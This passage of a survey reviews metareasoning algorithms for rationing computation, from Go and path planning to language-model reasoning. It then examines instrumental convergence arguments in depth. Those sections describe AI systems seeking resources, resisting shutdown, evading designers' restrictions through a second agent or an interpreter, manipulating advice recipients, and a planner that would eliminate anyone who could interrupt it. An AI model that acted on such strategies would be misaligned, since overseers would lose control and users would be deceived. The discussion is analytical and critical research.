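Hay and colleagues also found that the planner can't score each computation separately and always choose the highest, as a gambler can with machines in the standard bandit problem. When the machines are independent, the gambler can use a score called the Gittins index, which depends only on a machine's own record. For the planner, suppose action A is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, action B is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and the value of action C is known. The planner can learn the exact value of A or B, for a penalty of 0.2 each.

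If C is worth 0, the planner should investigate A first, for an expected total of 1.05 against 1.01 for starting with B. If C is worth 1, it should start with B, for 1.20 against 1.14 for starting with A, even though A and B are unchanged. This is because a bad result for B would make the planner switch to C if C is worth 1, but not if C is worth 0, since even the lower value of B is better than 0. The planner therefore can't value a computation about one action without considering the alternatives.

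Their first approximation, the blinkered policy, does take them into account. For each action in turn, it assumes that all further computation will concern that action alone, holds the best alternative fixed, and finds the best policy for this smaller problem. It would solve the earlier example of two tests on one rival, in which neither test was worth running on its own. It requires each computation to bear on only one action, so it still fails when several routes share a bridge. In trials with 25 actions, the blinkered policy had a lower total loss from bad choices and simulation penalties than every other method they tested. The single-step policy stopped improving as the penalty per simulation fell, because it quickly reached a belief state in which no single result could change its choice.

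### Sixty-four per cent at Go

A Go program has no ready-made probability distribution for the value of each move. Hay and colleagues therefore derived upper bounds that hold for any distribution of results between 0 and 1. If the leading move has average result X and another move has average x after n simulations, then N more simulations of the other move can bring an expected benefit of at most

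(2N(1 − X)/n) · exp(−1.37 (X − x)² n)

When the leading move is at 0.6, a move at 0.5 after 20 simulations gets a bound of 0.030 per simulation, and a move at 0.3 after 20 simulations gets 0.003. A move at 0.3 after only five simulations gets 0.086, because the program has little evidence against it. These bounds are loose, but the program mainly needs them to rank its options.

Hay and colleagues put this rule into Pachi, a strong Go program, and played it on a 9×9 board against Pachi's own UCT engine. The modified program used the bounds only to choose which immediate move to simulate, and left the rest of the tree to UCT. It stopped early if no simulation seemed worth a small fixed penalty, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. In matches of 1,000 games, its highest win rate was 64 per cent, at 10,000 simulations per move. The advantage was smaller at lower simulation counts,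 where stopping early led to poor moves, and at higher counts, where extra simulations later in the game added little.

A score of 64 per cent over 1,000 games is far higher than luck would explain. But UCT was not Pachi's most powerful engine, and Hay and colleagues chose it because the features of stronger engines would have obscured the effect they wanted to measure. The method also has a theoretical gap. As *A Stochastic Process Model of Classical Search* (2015) points out, the formalism covers only the choice at the root of the tree. It treats each immediate move as a slot machine with a fixed average payout, although the payout depends on what the player does next.

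### Learning the weights

Callaway and colleagues wanted a method that would look further ahead than the single-step rule without solving the whole decision process. Their starting point is that the benefit of a computation, if the planner continues well afterwards, normally lies between two quantities that are easier to work out. The lower one is the myopic value of information, VOI₁, which is the benefit if the planner acts straight after this computation. The upper one is the value of perfect information, VPI. Their algorithm, Bayesian metalevel policy search (BMPS), estimates the value of computation as a weighted mixture:

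VOC(C, b) ≈ w₁ · VOI₁(C, b) + w₂ · VPI(b) + w₃ · VPI_sub(C, b) − w₄ · cost(C)

VPI_sub is the value of perfect information about only the facts that C helps settle. The first three weights add up to 1, and the fourth is at least 1 because starting a line of thought usually commits the planner to later computations.

In the example of two tests on one rival, the myopic value of the first test is 0, the value of perfect information is 0.25, and each test carries a penalty of 0.1. With all the weight on perfect information and w₄ = 1.5, the formula gives 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10, which is correct because the planner runs one and a half tests on average. BMPS has to learn such weights, so it tries a set on simulated problems, records the average reward, and uses Bayesian optimization, a method for tuning a few numbers with few trials, to pick the next set.

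Callaway and colleagues first tested BMPS on a yes-or-no prediction with at most 29 computations. It came within about 5 per cent of the best possible policy at every penalty per computation tested, and beat the single-step policy by 7 to 36 per cent wherever the best policy made more than one observation. They also fitted a weighted mixture directly to the exact value of computation. The best weights depended strongly on the penalty. Most of the weight went to perfect information when the penalty was close to zero, but all of it went to the myopic value when the penalty was 0.1 or more, which reduced the mixture to Russell and Wefald's single-step formula.

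In the second task, the planner chose among two to five options. The third task was a planning problem. Each place in a branching tree had a hidden reward of 1 or −1, and the planner could accept a penalty to reveal it before choosing a path.

| Method | Choosing an option | Planning a path (per step) |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible policy | 0.660 | too slow to compute for larger trees |
| BMPS | 0.654 | 0.392 |
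| Blinkered policy | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| Single-step policy | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Always compute as much as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

The blinkered policy was slightly better at choosing an option, where its assumption of independent actions holds, but it needed a special extension to handle the tree. A general-purpose deep learning method scored only 0.58 on the first of these tasks, despite more than five times as much training. This suggests that much of BMPS's success comes from giving it the right quantities to combine.

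The figures in the table don't include the time spent on metareasoning. Callaway and colleagues counted that time in their tornado example. In it, a manager has 24 hours of simulations to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate. Each city starts with a 10 per cent probability of needing evacuation. Evacuating a city loses 1, and leaving people in a city the tornado hits loses 20, so the manager should evacuate unless the probability is below 5 per cent. One reassuring simulation lowers the probability to exactly 5 per cent, so by the single-step rule that simulation is worth nothing. A second reassuring simulation lowers it to 3.3 per cent, and the expected loss from not evacuating falls to 0.67.

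BMPS took between one and three milliseconds to choose the next simulation, while each simulation took between 15 minutes and 16 hours. Even when Callaway and colleagues assumed that the choice took over a thousand times longer than it did, metareasoning used up the time for at most one simulation, and the manager still did better than one who spread the simulations evenly. The scenario is hypothetical and favours metareasoning because the object-level computations are slow. In chess or Othello, where scoring a position takes microseconds, a few milliseconds per choice would be far too long.

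The designers of BMPS acknowledge two other limits. Computing the exact value of perfect information takes time that grows exponentially with the number of unknown facts. The method also assumes that the planner has an exact model of its own computational architecture. The designer supplies this model, the metalevel decision process, which lists the available computations, the probability of each result and the penalty for each run.

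### When the later choices are the planner's own

In *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, Sezener and Dayan (2020) addressed the gap that Hay and colleagues had left below the root of the tree. They begin with two rooms, one with two closed boxes and one with five. A player picks a room and then keeps the contents of one box. If each box is equally likely to hold £100 or nothing, both rooms are worth £50 to a player who has to pick blindly. If the player can look inside the boxes after entering, the first room is worth £75 and the second nearly £97.

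Sezener and Dayan call the blind figure the static value of an action. It is what the action is worth if the planner does no more computing and takes the option with the highest average value at each later choice. The dynamic value is what the action would be worth, on average, if the planner settled every remaining uncertainty before each later choice and then took the best option. They prove that the action's value lies between the two for any fixed, finite set of further computations.

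Either figure can serve as f in their value of computation:

VOC(C) = E[ maxₐ f(a) after C ] − maxₐ f(a) now

Russell and Wefald's formula instead subtracts the new estimate of the old favourite. At the root of the tree, a computation therefore has no value unless it might change the next action. Suppose the ring road has two exits, worth 10 and 9, and the route through town is worth 7. A simulation would change the estimate for the second exit to 12 or 6 with equal probability. The van should start on the ring road in either case, so the older formula gives the simulation no benefit. Sezener and Dayan's formula, using static values, gives it a benefit of (12 + 10)/2 − 10 = 1, because the driver can choose the better exit on arrival.

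Sezener and Dayan prove that always running the computation with the highest VOC, by either measure, will find the best action if the planner has unlimited time. The older formula, which uses static values, lacks this guarantee because it can stop too early. But Sezener and Dayan attach no penalty to a simulation, and the planner simply uses its budget, so their method addresses which computations to run and gives little guidance on when to stop.

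In their first experiment, the planner moved down a tree with 128 possible endpoints, and each move went the intended way three times out of four. With at most 128 simulations, the static measure beat UCT, the method of Hay and colleagues, and two other methods when neighbouring endpoints had similar values. Part of this lead came from using that similarity, which the other methods could not do. When the endpoints' values were unrelated, one of the other methods, a Bayesian version of UCT, did equally well. The second experiment used peg solitaire on a 4×4 board with nine pegs. The static measure left the fewest pegs when few simulations were allowed. With more simulations, the dynamic measure matched the best competing method, as expected if it suits planners with a lot of computing still to do.

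All these comparisons give every method the same number of simulations, but the new methods take longer to choose each simulation. Sezener and Dayan consider this extra time the main drawback of the new methods, and think they may be worthwhile only if simulations are slow.

### Thinking while the world moves

In the models so far, the world does not change while the planner thinks, apart from a steady penalty for delay. But a drone that hovers while it plans has to counteract gravity, and a sandstorm may be approaching a Mars rover. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, 2015) models such cases. The planner's object-level problem is to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost in a world with random events. It can think only while taking an action called NOP ("no operation"), whose effect on the world depends on the problem. For a van approaching a junction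 at speed, NOP would mean rolling on towards the junction.

They describe the planning algorithm as a Turing machine B, the standard mathematical model of a computer. At any moment B is in some configuration χ, which records everything in its memory and how far it has got. If the world is in state s, the planner's current recommendation is the action f(s, χ). The metareasoning problem is a new MDP whose states are pairs (s, χ), one part for the world and one for the planner. In each state there are only two options. The planner can take the recommended action, which changes s and leaves χ alone. Or it can choose NOP, and then the pair (s, χ) becomes (s′, χ′) with probability

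T(s, NOP, s′) · T_B(χ, χ′)

where T describes the world and T_B describes the next step of the algorithm.

The model therefore represents the planner's state of computation in full detail, alongside the world. But the algorithm's next step doesn't depend on the world state s, so in the model nothing in the world can slow the algorithm down, damage it or switch it off. A rover planning with this model could account for a sandstorm reaching it while it computes, but not for the possibility that the storm damages its processor.

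Lin and colleagues prove that the metareasoning problem can be solved in time polynomial in the time B needs to solve the original problem. To show this, they run B to the end, record every configuration it passes through, pair each with every world state, and solve the resulting MDP by a standard method. With 10,000 world states and 1,000 configurations, this gives ten million pairs. The bound seems encouraging compared with the hardness results of Conitzer and Sandholm.

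They explain why it has little practical use. By the time the planner has listed all the configurations, it has already solved the problem it was deciding whether to work on. The extra work is also large enough that the planner would have to decide how much time to give it, which restarts the regress. And if the planner doesn't know in advance how B will behave, it has to learn this from experience, which is harder still.

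### Forecasting the next improvement

Lin and colleagues' practical method forecasts B's progress instead of simulating it. It uses Bounded RTDP (BRTDP), an anytime algorithm that keeps an upper and a lower bound on the expected cost of each action and tightens them as it runs. When interrupted, BRTDP recommends the action with the lowest upper bound. To estimate the value of another cycle of thinking, they make the single-step assumption and assume that the upper bounds will fall by between zero and the amount they fell last time.

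Suppose the recommended action has an upper bound on cost of 50 that last fell by 2, while a rival has an upper bound of 53 that last fell by 10. In the better version of their method, both bounds next fall by the same fraction ρ of their last drop, with ρ equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The new bounds are then 50 − 2ρ and 53 − 10ρ, so the rival has the lower bound when ρ is above 3/8. The expected saving from being able to switch is about 1.56. If NOP leaves the world unchanged, the planner should compute for another cycle when NOP costs less than this saving. The method needs no training data, since all its forecasts come from the run in progress.

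Lin and colleagues also introduced the metareasoning gap, which measures how much a planner could gain by thinking at the right times. The gap is the cost of following the initial rough policy divided by the cost under the best possible metareasoning. They can't compute the second cost, so they use the cost of the best policy when thinking costs nothing, which gives an upper bound on the gap. Their tests used a 100-by-100 grid with strong winds.

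| World | Cost of initial policy | Lowest possible cost | Gap at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly shifting winds, cost of thinking varied | 1,089 | 103.9 | 10.5 |
| Randomly shifting winds, cost of acting varied | 767.3 | 68.1 | 11.3 |
| Very costly starting cell | 979 | 113.5 | 8.6 |
| Wind moves the planner as it thinks, recovery hard | 251.4 | 66 | 3.8 |
| Wind moves the planner as it thinks, recovery easier | 119.4 | 66 | 1.8 |

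In the first two rows, where the planner stayed in place while thinking, the method beat every alternative at every setting. The alternatives included thinking for a fixed number of cycles at the start and thinking with a fixed probability at each step, both of which needed tuning for each setting. In the third world, the method learned to leave the high-penalty cell quickly and think elsewhere.

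The method did poorly in the fourth. There the wind usually blew away from the goal, so the best plan was to think for one to three cycles and then go. The agent sometimes drifted into a cell it had never analysed. It had no previous drop to forecast from there, so it had to think again, and meanwhile the wind could carry it into another unfamiliar cell. When Lin and colleagues added a helpful wind along the northern edge, the method did much better, even though the gap at the start was smaller. They also tried forecasting several cycles ahead instead of one, but the errors accumulated and the method performed worse.

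### Plans that expire

Deadlines can also rule out some plans before others. For example, a plan that uses a train is worthless if the planner finishes computing it too late to catch the train. Researchers call this problem situated temporal planning. Time is measured from the start of planning, and external events happen at fixed times.

*A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution* (Elboher, Bensoussan and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that Shahaf Shperberg and colleagues proposed in 2019. The 2019 model leaves out the details of the search and treats it as a set of processes, each working on one partial plan. Each process has a performance profile, which gives the probability that it will finish within a given computing time, and a probability distribution over its deadline. The metalevel divides computing time among the processes to maximize the probability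 that at least one delivers a plan that is still usable. Finding the best schedule is NP-hard in general, but dynamic programming solves the problem when the deadlines are known.

The practical rule scores each process by how much an allocation of time now would help, minus a fraction γ of how much it would help after a delay. Suppose five seconds of work would complete plan A with probability 0.6, but only if it starts now, and would complete plan B with probability 0.7 whether it starts now or five seconds later. A planner that picks the plan more likely to succeed works on B and lets A expire, so it completes a plan with probability 0.7. Working on A first and then B raises that probability to 1 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.88. Because delay doesn't reduce B's chances, the rule chooses A unless γ is below about 0.24. Elboher and colleagues report that Shperberg's group built this rule into an existing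 temporal planner in 2021 and got the best results then known on problems where external deadlines matter.

Elboher and colleagues then let the planner start acting before it has a complete plan. In their example, a traveller must reach terminal C of an airport within 30 minutes. A train leaves in six minutes and takes 22, with an 80 per cent chance of stopping next to the terminal. Working out the rest of the train plan takes eight minutes. A taxi takes 22 minutes including the call, plus one or ten minutes to pay, and working out the taxi plan takes four or eight minutes. The two values in each pair are equally likely.

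A planner that must finish planning before it acts can't take the train, because the train leaves before it finishes. It can only work on the taxi plan, which succeeds if the computation is short and the payment is quick. The probability of both is 0.25. A planner that can act on an unfinished plan spends four minutes on the taxi plan and takes the taxi if both conditions hold. Otherwise it boards the train and completes the plan on the way. It succeeds with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.85.

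Boarding the train rules out the taxi, though, so committing early can make the goal unreachable. Elboher and colleagues tested several rules on sliding-tile puzzles with tight time limits. Most methods did well when moves were quick, but those that could not act while planning fell behind as moves took longer. Of the rules that ran in under a second, the best first scheduled the moves as late as the deadline allowed, then allocated the computing time. Finding an exact solution was infeasible with more than two processes.

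### Committing to an action before the search ends

These tests used snapshots of a search with known statistics. A working planner has to estimate its chances during the search, and early estimates are often far too optimistic. In ordinary planning such an error wastes a few steps of search, but here it can make a robot start an action it can't undo. Coles, Karpas and colleagues (2024), in *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks*, therefore accounted for how further search improves the estimates, which gives the planner a reason to wait before committing to an action.

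Their full model is far too slow to solve while planning. They worked out a restricted case, similar to the single-step assumption, with one more computation and one more chance to act, but even that took too long to solve. Under their final, simpler rule, the planner starts an action if this raises the estimated probability of success by more than a set threshold, and only after the search has explored at least ten nodes that follow from that action. If an unexplored action looks promising, the planner searches there first.

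Coles and colleagues tried this on problems from a robot logistics competition, with one to three robots, and varied the simulated speed of the computer. With a slow computer, a planner that could act before it finished planning solved more problems than one that had to finish first. The difference shrank as the computer got faster. They think finishing the plan first may even work better on a fast enough computer, since an early action can commit the robot to a worse plan. They suggest using the approach for space robots, because processors in space run at least ten times slower than those on Earth.

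*Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning* (2024) applies a metalevel decision process to robots that must plan both a sequence of steps, such as picking up a cup, and the exact movements for each step. The robot starts with several outline plans, and each metalevel action spends time filling in the movements for one of them. The state includes the clock, the planning time and the time execution will take, because a plan is useful only if the robot can finish and execute it before the deadline.

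For any planner, a rule that decides how much to compute has to do better than a fixed amount of computation. *When More Planning Hurts* (2026) tests a planner that learned from data. With a threshold rule, the planner solved 8 of 20 unfamiliar problems and took 95.8 seconds of planning. When it always made eight updates to the plan, it also solved 8 and took 94.6 seconds.

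## Instrumental convergence arguments applied to planners, 2008–2021

The planners described so far ration the computing power they have. According to instrumental convergence arguments, which come from a separate literature on the dangers of advanced AI, a capable enough planner would also try to get more computing power and to stay switched on. Most of these arguments assume that the planner represents more about itself than the speed of its own search.

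### Omohundro's chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the first well-known instrumental convergence argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", or tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. These include tendencies to model their own operation and to improve themselves.

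In a short conference talk published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gives the example of a robot built to play chess. He defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. Once the robot is powerful enough, those actions include changing its own software or hardware. A better search algorithm would improve every future game, so finding one could be worth far more than finding a good move.

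Whether a planner has a reason to improve its own search depends partly on the period its utility function covers. Suppose the van's planner could spend an hour rewriting its search, and the new version would save ten seconds on every round. After 360 rounds, the rewrite would have saved more time than it took. A planner whose utility function covered years of deliveries would therefore have a reason to do the rewrite, but one whose utility function covered only this morning's round would not.

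Changing itself is also risky for the robot. An error that altered its goal would spoil every later game by the standard of its present goal. Omohundro therefore expects the system to study itself in detail before it modifies anything. He also expects it to work out exactly what its goal is, since programmers may have left the goal implicit in a complicated algorithm, and later versions will need a clear statement of it when they modify themselves. The other drives follow more directly, because the robot can't play chess if it is turned off, and more space, time, matter and energy would help with almost any goal.

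To do all this, the robot must represent its own program as something its actions can change and predict how a changed robot would play, so its world model must include a model of itself. Omohundro treats careful self-modelling as a conclusion of the argument, but the argument applies only if the robot already has a rough self-model. If its world model contained only the board and the pieces, rewriting its code would never be among its options. Omohundro requires only "at least some ability to model the future effects of its actions", which an ordinary chess program also has, but only for effects on the board.

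Designers might try to prevent self-improvement by making the system feel sick at even the thought of changing its source code. Omohundro thinks a capable system would find a way to improve itself without changing that code. It could build a second agent to run the improved computations, or it could write an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) on top of its existing code and make all its changes there.

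Both tricks work because the aversion applies to one kind of act while the goal still rewards the result. An aversion to the result, however the system brought it about, would also cover the second agent. Omohundro considers it hopeless to block every route, but he only gives examples of restrictions that fail and does not prove that all of them must. The tricks also require a more detailed self-model, because the robot must distinguish its own source code from other programs that would serve the same goal.

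### Bostrom on when more intelligence is worth having

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis and stated it more cautiously. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argues that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue some of the same subgoals, because these would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and gives the example that most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

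His argument for self-preservation applies to agents whose goals extend some way into the future. An agent that still exists later can do more to achieve its goal, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on survival itself. A program that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one computer, as long as something with the same goal survives. The agent therefore has to represent a future system that pursues its goal, which could be a different phone from the one it runs on now.

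Bostrom expects many agents to seek better reasoning because it leads to better decisions, but he adds several qualifications. An agent with reliable expert advisers may need little intelligence of its own. Knowledge takes time to acquire and space to store. An agent with inconsistent beliefs can lose money to a clever bookmaker, but one that never bets may do better to save the effort of correcting them. As an example from nature, he cites the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

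Bostrom notes that, in the standard model, information that will never affect a decision has no value, which is the principle behind Russell and Wefald's value of computation. He says the incentive for cognitive enhancement is very strong in one special case, where the agent's goals are fairly unbounded and it could become the first superintelligence, with a decisive advantage over everyone else.

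Bostrom argues that even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use resources from the rest of the universe to build computers that work out better uses for the planet, or defences to protect it. With self-replicating space probes, expansion would take so little effort that even a small benefit would justify it. Without such technology, or if rivals already held the resources, expansion might not be worthwhile.

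In a footnote to "The Superintelligent Will", Nick Bostrom considers an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check quickly becomes less useful than the one before. But if checking has no downside and the agent has nothing better to do, it never has a reason to stop checking or acquiring resources for more checks.

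This is the stopping problem from the early work on metareasoning, with no penalty for computation. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that something is wrong with the paperclips, and each check, with any repair it leads to, halves that chance. If a correct set is worth 1, the first four checks are worth 0.005, 0.0025, 0.00125 and about 0.0006. The agent should stop after three checks if the penalty per check is 0.001, and after thirteen if it is a millionth. Even a tiny penalty therefore limits the checking, but it has to be part of the agent's utility function.

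### Tools that only display the answer

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected that people worried about AI were overlooking a safer kind of system. His example, reposted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can. He says it does not maximize any utility, though an observer could fit a utility function to its behaviour, as they could to any behaviour.

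Karnofsky says that a tool and an agent differ in one instruction, in a passage quoted in Gwern Branwen's opposing essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Both first calculate which action A would maximize a parameter P, given data D. An agent then carries out A, while a tool displays A in a form the user can understand, along with its likely consequences and other high-scoring actions.

Karnofsky distinguishes two kinds of program that calculate which action would raise some quantity P. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool reports it to the user. If programmers can separate the calculation from this second step, they can choose which kind to build. Karnofsky thought that they could do this with most or all of the software then in use, including the chess program Rybka and IBM's question-answering system Watson. A tool finds the action that would raise P but has no instruction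 to raise P, so he sees no reason to expect it to deceive the user about its results.

The van's planner is a tool in this sense because it shows a route and the driver decides whether to take it. D contains roads and parcels, and doesn't need to contain the phone. The separation is less clear for planners that have to act before they finish planning. In the earlier airport example, a tool could display "board the train now", but the traveller would have to act without a complete plan to inspect.

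People can also follow bad advice. Branwen reports the philosopher Stuart Armstrong's point that a tool's summary might leave out a drawback that matters to people. Users will check less as they trust the tool more.

A different reply is that the best plan a tool finds will often be for the user to stop using it as a tool. A realistic plan has to make good use of whatever the user controls, including money, energy, influence and the tool itself. The tool may be better than any person at carrying out complicated work, so for almost any goal, the most effective plan might be to turn it into an agent with that goal. The plan might include this step only implicitly, for example by having the user copy the software into another system, or by having people consult the tool all the time and do whatever it recommends.

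For this reply to work, the program must appear in D as one of the user's resources, but it need not recognize that resource as itself. If a list of the company's assets includes "route planner, version 3", a tool could recommend putting version 3 in charge of the vans without any record that it is version 3. Perlis's leaking robot, by contrast, had to identify which robot it was. The tool's plan also has to be better than every alternative, and it takes effect only if someone accepts it.

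### Services with bounded tasks

The engineer Eric Drexler developed a fuller alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He accepts that many goals would lead a system to seek resources, and recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's remark that a program whose goal was to play the best possible chess could serve it by converting everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. But he argues that the instrumental convergence thesis applies only to goals of indefinite scope and duration. Google's translation system, for example, has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given, and more intelligence would not give it a further goal.

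He draws this conclusion from another of Bostrom's theses, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If that is true, a superintelligent system could have a goal so limited that survival and extra resources would not help achieve it.

Drexler expects people to get the benefits of advanced AI from many separate services. One system translates, another designs bridges, and others develop better translation and design systems. A service provider has no need to expand its own capabilities because development services do this. Other development services produce those services in turn, a regress Drexler calls "loopy, not infinite".

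His argument relies largely on penalizing systems for the time and computing power they use. Developers who do this while optimizing a system for one task tend to remove whatever the task doesn't require. Scheming, such as planning to take over more servers, also takes computing power and may depend on knowledge that the developers left out to save resources. If a translation is worthless after two seconds and renting a server takes a minute, no plan that includes renting a server can earn a positive score.

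Omohundro's robot works around limits that obstruct its goal, whereas Drexler treats limits as part of the goal. A system that scores only for finishing within two seconds gains nothing by escaping the two-second limit. This argument depends on developers writing the limits into the measure of success. Bostrom's paperclip maker has a task that sounds bounded, but it can keep checking its work forever because its goal includes no penalty for checking.

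Drexler has a similar answer to the worry that an adviser would manipulate its clients. Suppose an unfamiliar route would save the van driver 20 minutes, but the driver would follow it only 50% of the time. A familiar route would save 12 minutes, and the driver would follow it 90% of the time. If the planner is scored on the time actually saved, the familiar route would score 10.8 minutes on average and the unfamiliar one 10. The planner would score even higher if it exaggerated the merits of the unfamiliar route, since getting the driver to follow it 90% of the time would raise its average to 18 minutes.

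Drexler proposes scoring advice by its expected result if the client follows it. The routes are then worth 20 and 12 minutes no matter how likely the driver is to accept them, so persuasion adds nothing to the score.

He claims that highly capable AI can work this way, but he doesn't think it always will. Companies that compete for users may prefer systems that tell people what they like to hear. He also warns against giving a learning system full internet access and the objective of maximizing the money that flows into an account.

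### Choosing what to compute as a form of action

Branwen gives two reasons why tools will lose out to agents, the first of which is economic. If a person who approves a program's trades accounts for half of the delay, improving the program can at most double the speed of the whole process, so firms that need to move faster will remove the person.

Branwen's second reason is that a program's choices about what to compute, and for how long, are already actions, and that programs that make these choices well become more intelligent. He finds examples at every level of a neural network, a program that learns from data by adjusting many numerical weights. The network can choose which part of an image to examine and when to stop. A training program can choose which examples to learn from and what new data to request, and another program can choose the network's design. The actions reach the outside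 world only at the last level.

A learner that chooses its own examples can need far fewer of them. Suppose it has to find the point on a line where the correct answer changes from no to yes, to within a thousandth of the line's length. With randomly placed examples, it would need on the order of a thousand. If it can choose each example, it can keep testing the midpoint of the remaining stretch and will need only ten.

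Branwen adds what he calls a trivial proof that an agent does at least as well as a tool. An agent can always decline to act, which makes it as good as a tool, and it does better when acting helps. He notes that this assumes enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. The proof also leaves out the time spent choosing, as the node counts for MGSS2 did.

A bigger difficulty is that "action" covers very different things. When a network processes one corner of an image again, it changes only its own later computation, whereas renting a server changes the world outside the program. Branwen replies that there is no hard boundary between an algorithm and its environment, only a series of layers, and that an algorithm can achieve more as it models and controls more of them. But most of his evidence comes from the inner layers, and controlling one layer doesn't automatically give a program access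 to the next. For example, Hay and colleagues' planner chooses from a fixed list of computations and can't add the option of acquiring hardware.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a program whose planning extends from its own search to the outside world, in a passage that *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* also reproduces. A tool with a sophisticated search might begin by planning the search, including where to look first, what data to gather and how to use the available computing power. It might then find a plan that starts with acquiring more computing power and eliminating anyone who might interrupt. Planning the search is ordinary metareasoning. To find a plan like this one, the program that manages the search must also model other computers, people, and what each could do to the search.

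Software can also influence the world without any such model. Branwen suggests that Google Maps may not be a pure tool. Its directions change the traffic, its users' phones send back data on the new traffic, and Google is doubtless testing different versions to increase use. Over time this process could select versions that shape people's behaviour, although no part of the software has a model of itself doing so.

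### Better planners as the common subgoal

Some defenders of instrumental convergence reduce the lists of Omohundro and Bostrom to the single subgoal of making more or better planners for the current goal. They define planning as using a model of the world to predict the results of possible actions, then taking those with good predicted results. If no obvious action achieves the goal, a planner can leave the rest to a later planner in a better position.

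That later planner is usually the planner's own future self, since that is the one it can most easily affect. Self-preservation keeps the future planner in existence, and protecting the goal keeps it working on the right problem. Better reasoning and more information improve its plans, and resources let it carry out plans it otherwise couldn't. Everyday behaviour can fit the pattern too, as when someone crossing a lobby looks up from their phone, sees the door, and is better placed to reach for the handle a moment later.

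These definitions are so broad that the claim is almost true by definition. Its defenders accept this and offer it as a useful way to think about agency. Critics point out that the reduction could be reversed, since better planning helps an agent acquire and use resources just as resources help it plan. They also object that a planner that only improved its planning would never accomplish anything. The defenders answer that a planner should act directly whenever an obvious action leads to the goal.

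A planner can pursue the subgoal of planning better without having a self-model in its world model. In the metareasoning-partition example, the planner spent four seconds choosing where to look, which is a clear case of planning to plan better, and it needed only its two search rates and the time available to find the right split. Renting a server to speed up the search would also be planning to plan better, but to do that the planner would have to represent itself as a program that could run somewhere else.

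### A look-up table that seeks power

One objection to this reduction is that a machine could gather resources or prevent a shutdown without doing so to improve its planning. A machine could, for example, look up each action in a table that lists the best action for every possible situation. Its planning can't improve, because the table is already perfect and the machine does no other reasoning. Yet the actions in the table might still include gathering resources and preventing a shutdown.

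A theorem by Turner and colleagues in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) supports the objection. They start with a Markov decision process that has no reward function and ask which actions would be optimal under many different reward functions.

For example, suppose a delivery robot can either shut down for good or stay on and go to site A, B or C, where it remains. The robot is very patient, so only the reward in its final state matters. Any four different rewards can be assigned to "off", A, B and C in 24 ways. The highest reward goes to "off" in 6 of these and to one of the sites in the other 18, so staying on is optimal in three quarters of the assignments.

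Turner and colleagues measure the power of a state s by how well an optimal policy could do from there, averaged over reward functions R:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards, and V*(s) is the total discounted reward from s under the best policy for R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the robot receives that reward whatever it does next. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 0.5. The on state, with the three sites still available, has a power of 0.75, the expected value of the highest of three such rewards.

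Their general result depends on symmetry. Roughly, suppose the final outcomes available after one choice include a copy of those available after another. Then, for any assignment of rewards, at least as many rearrangements of those rewards favour the choice with more outcomes as favour the other. This version applies to policies that maximize average reward over the long run. In the example, a robot that maximized only its reward at the next step would have no tendency to stay on, because it would be comparing just one state with another.

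The proof does not address how the robot selects its actions. The researcher who wrote the model included "off" as a state in the environment. A look-up table, a search program and a neural network that took the same actions would implement the same policy, and none would need to represent itself. But the theorem covers only optimal policies, and its count of reward functions does not account for which ones designers would choose. A designer who wanted the robot to shut down could pick one of the 6 arrangements in which shutting down is best.

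The model also leaves out the time and resources that reasoning takes. An optimal policy already specifies the best action, so an agent following one would gain nothing from a faster processor for its own reasoning. It could still use computers as equipment if the environment contains tasks that computers can do. Omohundro's first reason for self-improvement, that a better algorithm leads to better decisions, doesn't apply to this agent.

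Defenders of the single subgoal reply that the table counts as a planner because it behaves like one. An observer could predict its actions by assuming that it sensibly pursues some goal. On this view, when the table's actions bring in money or keep the machine running, its planning improves because its later actions can achieve more of that goal, even though no entry has changed. This preserves the reduction, but "better planning" now means only being in a position to achieve more, so a system can plan to plan better without representing or altering its own computations.

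The table is also impossible to build for most purposes. An environment described by only 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10^30 possible states, and the table would need an entry for each one. A real machine has to work out most of its actions as it goes, with limited time and hardware, so unlike the table it could make better decisions with a faster processor or a better algorithm.

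## Neural networks and language models that ration their own reasoning, 2024–2026

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and every token takes computing power. Many models first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. This often improves the answer, but a model may also write hundreds of tokens about a question it could have answered immediately.

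A language model's reasoning could be modeled as a metalevel decision process in which each token is a computation and giving the answer is stopping. There are far too many possible texts to solve this process exactly, so researchers train the model to trade off accuracy against length, or they let the user or a separate program decide when it should stop.

### A price on every token

Nicolò De Sabbata and colleagues adapted Russell and Wefald's value of computation to training in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*. Their method, RaM, gives each chain of thought the reward

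R = log π(y | z, x) − log π(y | x) − γ · l(z)

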